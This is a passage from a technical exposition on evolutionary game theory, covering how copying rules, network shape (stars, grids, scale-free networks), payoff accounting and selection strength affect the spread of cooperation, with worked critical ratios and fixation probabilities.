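| 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 3.59 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 3.37 |

Members of a group all receive the same return from it, so within that group a contributor always earns less than a free-rider by the cost of contributing. Peers from different groups can have different numbers of contributors around them, so a contributor in one group can earn more than a free-rider in another. Consulting more peers does not necessarily help cooperation, which does better when a learner consults one peer from each of two groups than when it consults three from each.

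Lin and colleagues also let the learner include itself among the candidates. This lowers information diversity to (sq − q)/(sq + 1), because the learner belongs to every group it consults, so it and a peer never count as coming from different groups. Pairwise comparison is the case s = q = 1, where diversity is 0. The critical value of r is then 4, the size of the group, so selection favours contributing only when it raises the contributor's own payoff.

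The same idea explains the results for the donation game if we treat every tie as a group of two. Any two neighbours then come from different groups, so diversity is 1 for a learner who ignores its own payoff and consults at least two neighbours. For a learner who counts its own payoff as much as each neighbour's, diversity is 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5 with one, two, three and four neighbours. The last three values give the large-population critical ratios of 10, 7 and 6.

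Lin and colleagues prove that a rule with higher information diversity favours cooperation in every multiplayer social dilemma where a rule with lower diversity does, and in some others. The proof assumes that everyone belongs to the same number of groups, all of the same size, and uses an approximation for large populations that neglects most of the overlap between groups. Simulations on less regular structures, including one built from the membership of Senate committees, showed the same tendency.

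### When copying rules compete

These models give everyone the same kind of copying rule and keep it fixed. In *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a learner copies both the role model's behaviour and the way the role model chooses whom to copy. Individuals play public goods games on a hypergraph, and three copying rules compete:

- **Individual-biased.** The learner picks one of its groups at random, then copies a member with probability proportional to that member's fitness.
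- **Group-biased.** The learner picks a group with probability proportional to the group's fitness, which depends on its members' average payoff, then copies a random member.
- **Combined.** The learner uses fitness at both stages.

Under all three, the learner may pick itself and so change nothing. Because learners sometimes switch to a random combination of behaviour and copying rule, neither behaviour can take over permanently. Cooperation therefore counts as successful if cooperators make up more than half the population in the long run.

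If everyone in a large population belongs to two groups of four, an approximate formula gives a critical r of 1.6 if all learners use the group-biased rule, 3.1 if they all use the combined rule and 4 if they all use the individual-biased rule. The value of 4 equals the group size, as does the critical value in Lin and colleagues' model when a learner consults only one group. When all three rules compete, the critical value is again about 3.1.

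Groups with many contributors have high average payoffs, but the free-riders in them earn the most. The group-biased rule leads learners to copy members of these groups without favouring the free-riders. The rule also spreads along with cooperation. Cooperators who use it are more likely to keep cooperating than those who use other rules, and defectors who use it are more likely to start cooperating. On all 24 real networks that Wang, Yi and colleagues examined, the group-biased rule had the lowest critical value and was the most common rule among cooperators.

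The differences can be small, however. In a co-authorship network from the field of history, cooperators using the group-biased rule made up 15.1% of the population, compared with 12.8% for cooperators using the individual-biased rule and 12.7% for those using the combined rule. Together, cooperators were still a minority of about 41%. Across 16,469 artificial hypergraphs, the group-biased rule usually had only a narrow lead where it was the most common, and elsewhere its share could fall well below one third. The rule also requires learners to know how well whole groups are doing, and it has no effect in a population that forms a single group.

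### Playing with some individuals and copying others

Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, study populations with separate networks for playing and copying, as in the first section's example of the shopkeeper. Both networks are regular. Each individual has h partners to play with and g neighbours to copy from, and l individuals are in both sets. In a large population under weak selection, cooperation does better than chance if

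- b/c > hg/l under death-birth updating
- b/c > h(g + 2)/l under imitation updating.

Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds a critical value. Under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperation. For a player with four partners in the game and four neighbours to copy, the critical ratio for death-birth updating is 4 if all four partners are also neighbours it copies, 8 if two are, and 16 if only one is. If none are, no benefit is large enough. Copying creates clusters only on the copying network, and cooperators gain from a cluster only if they also play with its members. Partners who are not neighbours on the copying network are no more likely to cooperate than a random member of the population.

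Swapping the number of partners (h) with the number of neighbours to copy (g) changes the critical ratio under imitation updating but not under death-birth updating, because in imitation the learner's own payoff acts like extra competition on the copying network. With an overlap of three, the critical ratio under imitation is 8 for three partners and six neighbours to copy, but 10 for six partners and three neighbours to copy. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the formulas for both updating rules with 15 million simulated runs for each set of values. The small discrepancies between the formulas and the simulations shrank as the population grew from 100 to 500.

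Allen and colleagues extend the condition for death-birth updating to networks of any shape. A cooperator again competes with individuals two steps away on the copying network, but each rival's benefits come from its partners on the playing network. The calculation therefore uses random walks that take steps on the copying network and then one step on the playing network.

Neither paper works out the result for pairwise comparison, but the same method gives it for two regular networks. A cooperator now competes with its neighbours on the copying network. On average, the cooperator's playing partners differ from it in strategy for slightly longer than the playing partners of one of these neighbours do. The difference in coalescence time is exactly one, as it was on a single network, so the critical ratio is still 1 − N, whatever the overlap between the two networks. Separating the networks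 therefore cannot give cooperators an advantage under pairwise comparison, although it can destroy the one they have under death-birth updating.

### Judging success by how the neighbours are doing

A learner may also judge success by more than a role model's own payoff. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, which uses death-birth updating, an individual's success is

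own payoff + λ × average payoff of its neighbours

With a positive λ, an individual seems more successful when its neighbours are doing well. With a negative λ, what counts is doing better than the neighbours. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio when everyone has the same λ is

(b/c)* = [t_2 + λ(t_3 − t_1)] / [t_3 − t_1 + λ(t_4 − t_2)]

where t_n is the average coalescence time between the ends of an n-step walk. For 100 individuals with four neighbours each and no triangles in the network, this is (98 + 23λ)/(23 + 23λ). The ratio falls from 4.3 at λ = 0 to 3.2 at λ = 0.5, because cooperators now get some credit for the benefits they provide. At λ = −0.5 it rises to 7.5, and it grows without limit as λ approaches −1. Below that, selection does not favour cooperation at any benefit greater than the cost.

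The same change would have a larger effect on pairwise comparison. At λ = 1, a cooperator's success is its own payoff plus that of its neighbours, while the success of a neighbouring rival is the rival's payoff plus that of individuals two steps from the cooperator. The neighbours' payoffs cancel on average, which leaves the cooperator's payoff to be compared with that of individuals two steps away. The same comparison decides the outcome under ordinary death-birth updating, so pairwise comparison with λ = 1 has the same critical ratio as death-birth updating with λ = 0, which is 4.3 in this example. At λ = 0.5 the ratio is 9.0, compared with −99 under ordinary pairwise comparison. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even when a learner consults a single role model, if the learner judges both itself and the role model partly by their neighbours' payoffs.

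Xiong and colleagues also let λ vary between individuals and searched by computer for the values that most favour cooperation. On an office network of 410 people, the critical ratio fell from 15.2 to 0.34, so selection would favour even acts whose cost exceeds their benefit. But the average λ in that solution was 67, so neighbours' payoffs counted far more than an individual's own. Across the seven networks they studied, the average ranged from 31 to 237. They did not estimate λ from behavioural data, and they note that their model leaves out the costs of making such comparisons.

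## Networks in which some individuals have many more contacts

In most real social networks, a few people have far more contacts than everyone else. The effect of this is easiest to see when a strategy has a fixed payoff advantage, because then nobody's payoff depends on their neighbours.

### A fixed advantage on a regular network

Suppose every A-player earns Δ more than every B-player. On a regular network of degree k, take any tie between an A and a B. The B is the learner and the A its role model with probability 1/N × 1/k, and the reverse has the same probability. Each such tie is therefore equally likely to be used in either direction, and under the Fermi function A gains a member exp(βΔ) times as often as it loses one. This ratio is the same however many ties join As to Bs, and wherever those ties are. On every connected regular network, a single A-player therefore takes over with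 probability

ρ_A = (1 − exp(−βΔ))/(1 − exp(−NβΔ))

This matches the result for a well-mixed population, and it holds at any selection strength and from any starting position. With N = 101 and βΔ = 0.1, the chance of fixation is 9.5%, compared with 1.0% under neutral drift. A ring and a complete network give the same figure, although the ring takes much longer to settle. The result also holds when ties differ in weight, as long as each individual's weights add up to the same total.

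This argument no longer applies in a game, because the payoff difference varies from tie to tie. The argument also depends on the copying rule. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak proved a similar result, the isothermal theorem, for birth-death updating. Allen, Sample and colleagues show in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) that the death-birth version holds only to first order in the advantage. With the numbers above, an A-player's chance under death-birth updating is 9.4% on the complete network and 9.1% on the ring.

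### The star

A star has one central individual, the hub, and N − 1 outer individuals, the leaves, each connected only to the hub. Under pairwise comparison, reproductive value is proportional to degree, so under neutral drift a new strategy takes over with probability 1/2 if it starts at the hub and 1/(2(N − 1)) if it starts at a leaf. Maciejewski and colleagues obtain the same values from the exact formula for the star.

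In a star of 101 individuals, a newcomer with no advantage has a 50% chance of taking over if it starts at the hub and a 0.5% chance if it starts at a leaf. An advantage of βΔ = 0.1 raises these chances only to 55% and 0.6%. For a newcomer at a random position, the chance rises from 0.99% to 1.14%. On a regular network of the same size, the same advantage makes takeover more than nine times as likely as under neutral drift.

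The advantage has so little effect because takeover depends on very few decisions. After the hub adopts a strategy, each leaf is the learner about once, on average, before the hub is the learner again, and by then many leaves have copied the hub. One or two changes of strategy at the hub can therefore settle the outcome, which gives a small payoff advantage few chances to influence it.

The coalescence times from the earlier section on weak selection express this in one number. For a fixed advantage, the first-order result under pairwise comparison is

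ρ_A = 1/N + βΔ × t_1/(2N)

where t_1 is the average coalescence time between neighbours. It equals N − 1 on a regular network but only 3 − 4/N on a star. In a population of 101, weak selection therefore acts about 34 times more strongly on a regular network than on a star.

### Networks that amplify or suppress selection

A network amplifies selection if it makes better strategies more likely to take over, and worse ones less likely, than on a complete network of the same size. A suppressor does the opposite. The star is a suppressor under pairwise comparison. For example, when βΔ = −0.1, so that A is the worse strategy, a single A-player takes over a star of 101 individuals with probability 0.85%, compared with 0.0004% on a regular network of the same size.

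Changing the copying rule can turn an amplifier into a suppressor. The table shows the chance that a single A-player at a random position takes over, again with N = 101 and βΔ = 0.1. The "fan" has a hub and 50 pairs of outer individuals, and the ties to the hub are extremely weak compared with those within pairs.

| Network | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.5% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
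| Ring | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Star | 1.1% | 1.1% | 17.8% |
| Fan | 13.5% | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Under birth-death updating, the role model is chosen first. It is nearly always a leaf, and only the hub can copy a leaf. Under neutral drift, the hub is replaced in about 100 of every 101 steps and a given leaf only once in about 10,000, as follows from the replacement rates in *Fixation location in structured populations* (Brewster, Lippner and colleagues, 2026). To gain a leaf, A-players must first compete with all the other leaves to be copied by the hub, and the hub must then pass A on before it changes again. A's advantage helps at both stages, so A does about as well on a large star as a strategy with twice the advantage would in a well-mixed population.

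The fan amplifies selection under pairwise comparison because A has to win three comparisons to spread to a pair. The hub copies an A-player, a member of a B pair copies the hub, and the other member copies its partner. On a regular network, spreading to two individuals takes only two comparisons. Under birth-death updating, the hub almost never changes strategy, while its strategy keeps spreading to the pairs. The hub's initial strategy therefore takes over regardless of payoffs.

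Allen and colleagues call the fan a transient amplifier under death-birth updating because it stops amplifying selection when the advantage is large. With very many pairs, the amplification ends at a fitness ratio of about 1.6. Under pairwise comparison, the fan of 101 amplifies selection up to a ratio exp(βΔ) of about 9.5. When selection is weak, any network that amplifies it under one of these rules also does so under the other, because the first-order effect rises with t_1 under both.

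### Where newcomers start

A neutral strategy meets the first criterion for success, a takeover chance above 1/N, if it starts at the hub of a star, but not if it starts at a leaf. The criterion therefore makes sense only when the takeover chance is averaged over random starting positions. For a particular starting position, the right baseline is that position's reproductive value.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, confirmed in simulations that under death-birth updating this neutral baseline is proportional to degree on random and scale-free networks. Under birth-death updating it is proportional to 1/degree. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, prove that if each step is equally likely to follow either rule, the two effects cancel and the neutral chance is 1/N from every position.

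New strategies may not start at random positions, however. If they arise through mistakes in copying, they appear most often where individuals copy most. In a population of defectors everyone earns nothing, so all learners are equally likely to copy and mistakes are spread evenly. In a population of cooperators whose payoffs add up over games, the hub of a star earns far more than the leaves, so leaves copy the hub almost every time and the hub hardly ever copies a leaf. Maciejewski and colleagues calculate that with 100 leaves, a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation and β = 0.1, fewer than one new defector in a million appears at the hub.

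New defectors also appear almost twice as often as new cooperators in this example, because a leaf copies with probability close to 1 instead of 1/2. The second test, which compares ρ_C with ρ_D, must therefore include how often each kind of newcomer arises:

rate of new cooperators × ρ_C > rate of new defectors × ρ_D

Both fixation probabilities must be averages over the places where newcomers appear. The first test should also replace its baseline of 1/N with the chance that one such newcomer's strategy would take over if it were no different from the residents' strategy.

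### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

An earlier section showed that when payoffs are averaged, weak selection under pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in the donation game on an undirected network without self-ties. It can favour cooperation if individuals instead add up their payoffs from all their games.

Suppose a star has ten leaves, with b = 10, c = 1 and β = 0.05. The hub and five leaves cooperate, and the other five leaves defect. The hub receives 50 and loses 10 by cooperating, for a total of 40, while each defecting leaf earns 10. If a defecting leaf compares itself with the hub, it copies the hub's strategy with probability 0.82. If payoffs are instead averaged over contacts, the hub earns only 4 and the probability is 0.43.

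A defecting hub would do even better at first, with 50 from the five cooperating leaves, but its payoff would fall to zero as those leaves copied it. A cooperating hub's payoff rises as leaves copy it, reaching 90 when all of them cooperate. Accumulated payoffs therefore make a cooperating hub hard to displace once its neighbours have copied it.

For a large star under pairwise comparison and weak selection, Maciejewski and colleagues find that cooperation succeeds if b/c exceeds 3 with accumulated payoffs . *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* gives the exact critical ratio for newcomers at random positions when payoffs accumulate:

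(b/c)* = (3N² − 4N)/(N² − 8N + 8)

This is positive only if the star has at least seven individuals. It falls from 119 for seven individuals to 7.8 for 11 and 3.2 for 101.

Maciejewski and colleagues allow for copying errors but find the same limit for large stars. New defectors appear more often than new cooperators, but they appear more often at the leaves, where they are less likely to take over. Accounting for their location but not their greater frequency would give a critical ratio of 2. Under weak selection, the two effects cancel on every undirected network, because for each tie the extra errors at the poorer end have the same total reproductive value as the errors avoided at the richer end.

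Death-birth updating gives the opposite result on the star. A leaf that gives up its strategy copies the hub, whatever the hub earns. When the hub gives up its strategy, the leaves compete to be copied, and a cooperating leaf always earns c less than a defecting one. Increasing the benefit cannot close this gap, because every leaf receives the same amount from the hub. So with accumulated payoffs, pairwise comparison can favour cooperation on a network where death-birth updating cannot.

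*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* finds the same reversal in a "rich club", where a few central individuals are tied to everyone and all the others are tied only to them. With six central individuals and a very large number of others, the critical ratio is 23 under pairwise comparison and negative under death-birth updating. On several large stars joined at their hubs, both rules can favour cooperation. With five stars, the critical ratio approaches 2.1 under pairwise comparison and 1 under death-birth updating.

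### Costs paid once or for every partner

So far, a cooperator has paid c for each partner, so a hub gives and pays far more than a leaf. Other kinds of help have a fixed cost. Someone who divides a sum of money among friends spends the same however many friends there are, but each friend gets less when there are more. Someone who writes free software does the work once, and every neighbour can enjoy the full benefit. On a regular network, these differences only rescale b and c, and *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* proves that pairwise comparison never favours any of these forms of cooperation on such networks.

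On a star, the differences greatly affect the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, which the table gives for pairwise comparison under weak selection. Payoffs accumulate in every column except the second. When the benefit is shared, b is the total benefit a cooperator provides.

| Individuals | Cost and benefit per partner, averaged | Cost and benefit per partner | One cost, shared benefit | One cost, full benefit to each |
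|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2.4 | 119 | 2.2 | 34 |
| 11 | −2.6 | 7.8 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| 101 | −3.0 | 3.2 | 0.062 | 0.064 |

How cooperation distributes its benefits determines whether the critical ratio is positive, while costs affect only the ratio's size. The distribution of benefits is the same in the third and fifth columns, so their ratios are positive for the same networks.

Averaging, which divides each individual's total payoff by their number of partners, rules out cooperation under pairwise comparison when every partner receives the full benefit b. It does not rule out cooperation when each cooperator instead incurs one cost and divides a fixed benefit among their partners. The critical ratio on a star is then the same as in the third column.

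Selection can favour cooperation even when its benefit, b, is smaller than its cost to the cooperator, c. If each cooperator divides a fixed benefit among its neighbours, a cooperating leaf in a star network gives all of it to the hub, its only neighbour. The hub can therefore become rich even if b is small. Leaves then copy the hub, although cooperation makes them worse off. In a star of 500 individuals with b = 0.1 and c = 1, universal cooperation gives the hub a payoff of 48.9 and each leaf about −1. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* reports that, when new strategies arise rarely and selection strength is at its most favourable, the population would spend about 64% of its time in this state.

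This cannot happen when a cooperator gives b to each partner and loses c each time. If b is no greater than c, cooperators earn at most zero and defectors earn at least zero, so selection never favours cooperation.

The same paper calculated critical ratios under pairwise comparison for a million networks of 100 individuals. Each newcomer to a network linked to one existing member, usually a well-connected one. The ratio was often below 1 with one cost and a shared benefit, but always above 1 with costs and benefits per partner. These networks contain no closed loops, so they resemble stars more than most social networks do.

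The paper applied imitation updating to a real network of 379 scientists who had written papers together. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 7.2 when cooperators bore a cost and provided a benefit for each partner, and 2.6 when they bore a single cost and their partners shared a single benefit. In the second case, at a ratio of 2.6, universal cooperation would leave 75 of the scientists worse off than universal defection. Everyone would gain only if b/c reached 34.

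For death-birth updating with accumulated payoffs, Li and colleagues derived simple approximations for when cooperation does better than chance. If cooperators incur the cost separately for each partner, b/c must exceed the average degree. If they incur it once and split the benefit among their partners, b/c must exceed the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is N divided by the sum of 1/degree. The harmonic mean is lower than the average on any network where degrees differ. These thresholds agreed well with their simulations on random and scale-free networks, but they fail on the star, where the average degree is close to 2 but no benefit is large enough for cooperation to do better than chance.

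### Cooperation on scale-free networks

In a scale-free network, most individuals have few contacts and a few have very many. Researchers often build one by adding individuals one at a time and connecting them mostly to those who already have many contacts. Much of the interest in networks with uneven numbers of contacts comes from a 2005 paper by Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco, *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*.

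They simulated populations of 10,000 with an average degree of 4. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 1, a defector facing a cooperator earned T, which ranged from 1 to 2, and all other payoffs were zero. Everyone played all their neighbours and accumulated the payoffs. A learner picked one random neighbour and copied it only if it had earned more, with probability

(role model's payoff − learner's payoff)/(T × larger of their two degrees)

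The denominator is the largest possible difference, so the probability never exceeds 1. Suppose T = 1.5 and a learner with two neighbours has earned 2. If it picks a hub with 20 neighbours that has earned 12, it copies with probability 10/30, or one third.

Santos and Pacheco used pairwise comparison with proportional imitation. On networks in which some individuals had many more contacts, cooperation dominated over the whole range of T, the temptation to defect, and also in the snowdrift game. On regular networks, defectors took over in much of that range. Cooperation still did well in populations of only about 100, but it became weaker when they rewired the networks to remove the correlations that growth had created between individuals' degrees.

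Maciejewski and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the Fermi function, using scale-free networks of 2,500 individuals and a grid of the same size and average degree. With accumulated payoffs, cooperators were more common on the scale-free networks in all the social dilemmas they examined. With averaged payoffs, the advantage was much smaller, and in some games the grid supported more cooperation. They also cite three earlier studies in which averaging removed the advantage of scale-free networks.

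### The dispute over participation costs

In Santos and Pacheco's game no payoff is negative, so an extra contact can never lower a player's total. Naoki Masuda objected in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007) that keeping up a contact takes time and effort, whether or not a player cooperates. He found that subtracting even a fairly small amount from each player's payoff for every game removed the advantage of uneven networks, because well-connected players then earned less and others no longer copied them.

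On a regular network such a cost makes no difference, since it lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount. An exact calculation for the star with ten leaves shows its effect on an uneven network. Payoffs accumulate, and again b = 10, c = 1 and β = 0.05. Newcomers start at random positions, and their neutral chance of taking over is 9.1%.

| Participation cost per game | Single cooperator takes over | Single defector takes over |
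|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 18.3% |

With a participation cost of 5, two cooperators still gain 4 each from every game. But a cooperating hub now needs seven cooperating leaves to earn more than a defecting leaf, compared with three without the cost. A hub that has just started to cooperate is therefore much more likely to switch back before its neighbours have copied it.

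Under weak selection, the objection does not apply to newcomers at random positions. The general formula in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* depends only on the differences between the two strategies' costs and benefits, so a cost common to both strategies cancels out. The critical ratio of 3 for a large star therefore holds with any participation cost, provided β is small enough. Proportional imitation has no such weak-selection limit, so the objection does apply to Santos and Pacheco's simulations.

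In 2008 Santos, Marta Santos and Pacheco, who supported the original result, studied public goods games in which a cooperator either contributed a fixed amount to each of its groups or divided one fixed amount among them. Uneven networks helped cooperation more when cooperators divided the amount. This answers the concern that hubs would have to contribute implausibly large amounts to cooperate with everyone, but not Masuda's point, because only cooperators contribute, whereas cooperators and defectors both bear the cost of participating.

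Maciejewski and colleagues defend accumulated payoffs for a different reason, arguing that averaging makes individuals play different games. With averaging, a cooperating hub on a star with 100 leaves gives each leaf b at a cost to itself of only c/100, while a cooperating leaf bears the full cost c to give the hub b/100. Only accumulated payoffs keep the game the same for everyone, which allows fair comparisons between networks. They accept, however, that hubs may not have time to play with all their neighbours between changes of strategy.

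One study limited the number of games. In each step of its simulations, a random individual plays one neighbour with probability ω and otherwise compares payoffs with a neighbour. An individual's payoffs add up until it copies someone, then return to zero. Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than grids when ω was low. Cooperation peaked at about ω = 0.25 on scale-free networks, or three comparisons for every game, and at about 0.5 on grids.

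As ω approached 1, the difference between the networks almost disappeared. On the grid, some individuals happened to play more games than others and so earned more. Because of their higher earnings, they rarely copied anyone, which let them keep accumulating payoffs. They came to act much like hubs, although everyone had the same number of neighbours.

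## Strong selection and the time a population takes to settle

The weak-selection formulas use the arrangement of cooperators and defectors that neutral drift would produce. When β is larger, the payoffs and the arrangement affect each other.

On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, payoffs are averaged, and b = 5 and c = 1, a straight edge can separate a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.75, while the defector facing it has one and earns 1.25. Cooperators therefore tend to advance, which they could not do on the ring. But a cooperator that advances alone has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 0.25, while the defectors on either side of it earn 2.5, so it usually switches back. Under neutral drift, ragged edges are so common that the gains and losses from b almost cancel, and weak selection opposes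 cooperation. Under strong selection, the shape of the edges depends on the copying, so the neutral averages no longer apply.

### Where first-order results fail

Even on a ring of six, the first-order formula can predict the wrong direction for the effect of selection. The table gives the exact chances of takeover under death-birth updating, again with b = 5 and c = 1. A neutral newcomer would have a 16.7% chance.

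| β | Single cooperator, first-order estimate | Single cooperator, exact | Single defector, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 18.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 0.7% | 0.004% |

Selection helps a lone cooperator when β is small and hurts it when β is 2 or more. A lone cooperator earns −1. When a defector beside it gives up its strategy, the cooperator competes to fill the spot with another defector, who earns 0, and under strong selection the cooperator nearly always loses. Two adjacent cooperators earn 1.5 each and would win the same contest, but a lone cooperator rarely becomes a pair. Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017) show more generally, in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, that in the limit of strong selection a lone newcomer on a ring can spread under death-birth updating only if it earns more against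 the residents than they earn against each other.

The two tests of success also give different results at β = 2. A cooperator is still seven times as likely as a defector to take over, but both are less likely to do so than a neutral newcomer.

Selection strength can also change which strategy is favoured. This cannot happen in a well-mixed population with the Fermi function, but it does happen on the star with ten leaves from the previous section. With accumulated payoffs, the star's critical ratio is 7.8, so at b/c = 10 weak selection favours cooperators regardless of the participation cost. But at β = 0.05 and a participation cost of 5, a lone defector is nearly twice as likely to take over as a lone cooperator.

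Strong selection also widens the differences between updating rules. Suppose a newcomer on a ring has a fixed payoff advantage and β is extremely large. Under pairwise comparison it is certain to take over, because it never copies a neighbour who earns less. Under death-birth updating its chance is only 2/3. The first learner who can change strategy is equally likely to be any of three individuals, the newcomer or one of its two neighbours. If it is the newcomer, the new strategy disappears whatever its payoff.

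### Cooperators on a noisy grid

Szabó and Tőke ran the best-known simulations of strong selection under pairwise comparison. In their game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player on a square grid played its four neighbours and itself, and added up the payoffs. The grids had 200 to 1,000 players on each side, and the two strategies started in random positions.

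At β = 2, cooperators took over when T was below about 1.27, the two strategies coexisted up to 1.66, and defectors took over above that. At β = 10, cooperators survived up to T = 1.85 and made up about half the population at T = 1.4. Close to the upper limit, they formed scattered colonies that moved, split, merged and sometimes vanished.

These results seem to contradict the finding that weak selection under pairwise comparison opposes cooperation. Much of the conflict arises because players also play against themselves, which earns each cooperator an extra 1 and each defector nothing. Spread over the four games with neighbours, this bonus is equivalent to changing the payoffs to R = 1.25 and S = 0.25, with T unchanged and P = 0. S is now greater than P, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If T is below 1.25, cooperating is the better choice whatever the neighbours do, and if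 T is higher, the game becomes a coexistence game.

The structure coefficient from the section on weak selection is close to 1 on a large grid. With the adjusted payoffs, the weak-selection theory therefore also predicts that cooperators do well in this model, with the higher fixation probability whenever T is below 1.5.

With the adjusted payoffs, the two strategies would earn the same in a large well-mixed population when the share of cooperators is 0.25/(T − 1). At T = 1.4 this share is 63%, compared with 52% on the grid at β = 10. At T = 1.85, where cooperators die out on the grid, it is still 29%. The grid helps cooperators only in a narrow range. At β = 2 and T = 1.26, they eliminate the defectors, who would keep a small share of a well-mixed population. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that a grid allows cooperation to survive in a true prisoner's dilemma.

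The outcome also depends on the starting state. A random mixture on a large grid already contains many clusters, whereas a fixation probability describes a single newcomer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, point out that cooperation can never develop from one cooperator under the copying rule that Santos and Pacheco used. A lone cooperator earns nothing and its neighbours earn something, so none of them copies it. Its fixation probability is therefore zero, even though cooperators dominate the same model on scale-free networks when the population starts mixed.

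### Why there is no general formula

Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2015), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, asked how hard it is to calculate a takeover chance at arbitrary selection strength. They studied birth-death updating on networks that may contain one-way ties. A single newcomer appears at a random position, and there are two questions to answer:

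- Is its chance of taking over greater than zero?
- What is that chance, to within a given margin of error?

The answers use standard classes of problems from computer science. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and #P contains the corresponding problems of counting all the solutions. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes.

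If fitness equals payoff, with negative values counted as zero, the first question is at least as hard as any problem in NP and the second is at least as hard as any in #P. If the networks for playing and copying may differ, both are as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, the first question becomes easy, because every newcomer on a connected network has some chance, but the second remains as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

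The proof for the first question turns a logical formula into a network. The payoffs stop a newcomer's strategy from spreading from a position once about half of that position's neighbours have adopted it. At some positions, the strategy can therefore spread towards "true" or "false" for a given variable, but not both. The strategy can reach the whole network only if some choice of values makes the formula true. A fast method for calculating the chance of takeover would also quickly determine whether a formula can be made true, which is one of the hardest problems in NP.

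If P differs from NP, no fast method can answer these questions correctly for every network and every game, and no simple formula can cover all cases. Fast methods may still exist for weak selection or for particular kinds of network, and Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues give one for well-mixed populations. They leave open how hard the second question is when each strategy has a fixed fitness. Their proofs depend on birth-death updating and one-way ties, so they do not establish how hard the questions are for pairwise comparison on networks where all ties run both ways.

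### What simulation and approximation can do

A researcher can estimate the newcomer's chance of taking over by running the process many times and counting how often it does. Ten thousand runs give the chance to within about one percentage point on any network. This does not conflict with the hardness result, which covers cases that need extreme precision and cases in which a single run takes extremely long.

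Estimating small probabilities takes many more runs. Measuring a chance of 1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about a million runs. In the ten-player donation game from the section on well-mixed populations, a lone cooperator at β = 1 would succeed only four or five times in a million runs.

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible because the number of arrangements doubles with each added individual. Overton, Broom and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for approximating stochastic evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, replace the full set of arrangements with equations for the probability that each individual holds a given strategy. The simplest version takes computing effort proportional to N and, after rescaling, predicted takeover chances well on a wide range of networks. A second version takes effort proportional to N², but it also follows the population over time and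 is most accurate in the early stages. They tested both versions mainly on birth-death updating.

Fu and colleagues first simulate neutral drift on the network and record how many ties join players with different strategies for each number of A-players. They then treat the population as if only the number of A-players mattered, so they can use the exact formula for well-mixed populations with new step probabilities. For death-birth updating, the predictions stayed accurate at higher selection strengths on random regular networks than on scale-free ones, where payoffs soon become correlated with network position.

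In *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) compare the speed and accuracy of three families of numerical methods for the Moran process in well-mixed populations. They did this because researchers had been using different methods without checking them against each other.

### Two ways to measure time

A fixation probability does not say how long takeover takes. The unconditional time is the average number of steps until only one strategy is left, whichever it is. The conditional time is the average over only those runs in which the newcomer takes over. If ρ is the newcomer's chance of taking over, the two are related by

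unconditional time = ρ × (conditional time) + (1 − ρ) × (average time until the newcomer's strategy dies out)

In a well-mixed population of 100 under neutral pairwise comparison, the unconditional time, averaged over all runs, is 1,025 steps. The conditional time, averaged only over runs in which the newcomer takes over, is 19,602 steps. The unconditional time is much shorter because most newcomers disappear soon after they arrive, and these short runs dominate the average.

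The table compares this population with a ring of the same size. The neutral times for the ring are twice those that Altrock and colleagues derive for death-birth and birth-death updating, because a learner under pairwise comparison keeps its own strategy half the time.

| Steps, for 100 individuals | Well-mixed | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, until either strategy takes over | 1,025 | 9,900 |
| Neutral, when the newcomer takes over | 19,602 | 333,300 |
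| Newcomer with a fixed advantage, very large β | 1,025 | 9,900 |

A newcomer has the same chance of takeover on the ring as in the well-mixed population, with or without a fixed advantage, but a successful neutral newcomer takes 17 times as long to take over on the ring. Its block can grow or shrink only at its two ends, and most learners are elsewhere. In the well-mixed population, individuals with different strategies meet more often as the newcomer's strategy spreads.

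These times are longer than they could be even under strong selection, because many learners pick a role model who has the same strategy. This happens even when every comparison favors the newcomer. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) describes a well-mixed process without this delay. In the limit of strong selection, every step of that process moves the population one individual closer to its final state, so a single newcomer with the better strategy takes over a population of 100 in 99 steps.

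### When both strategies persist

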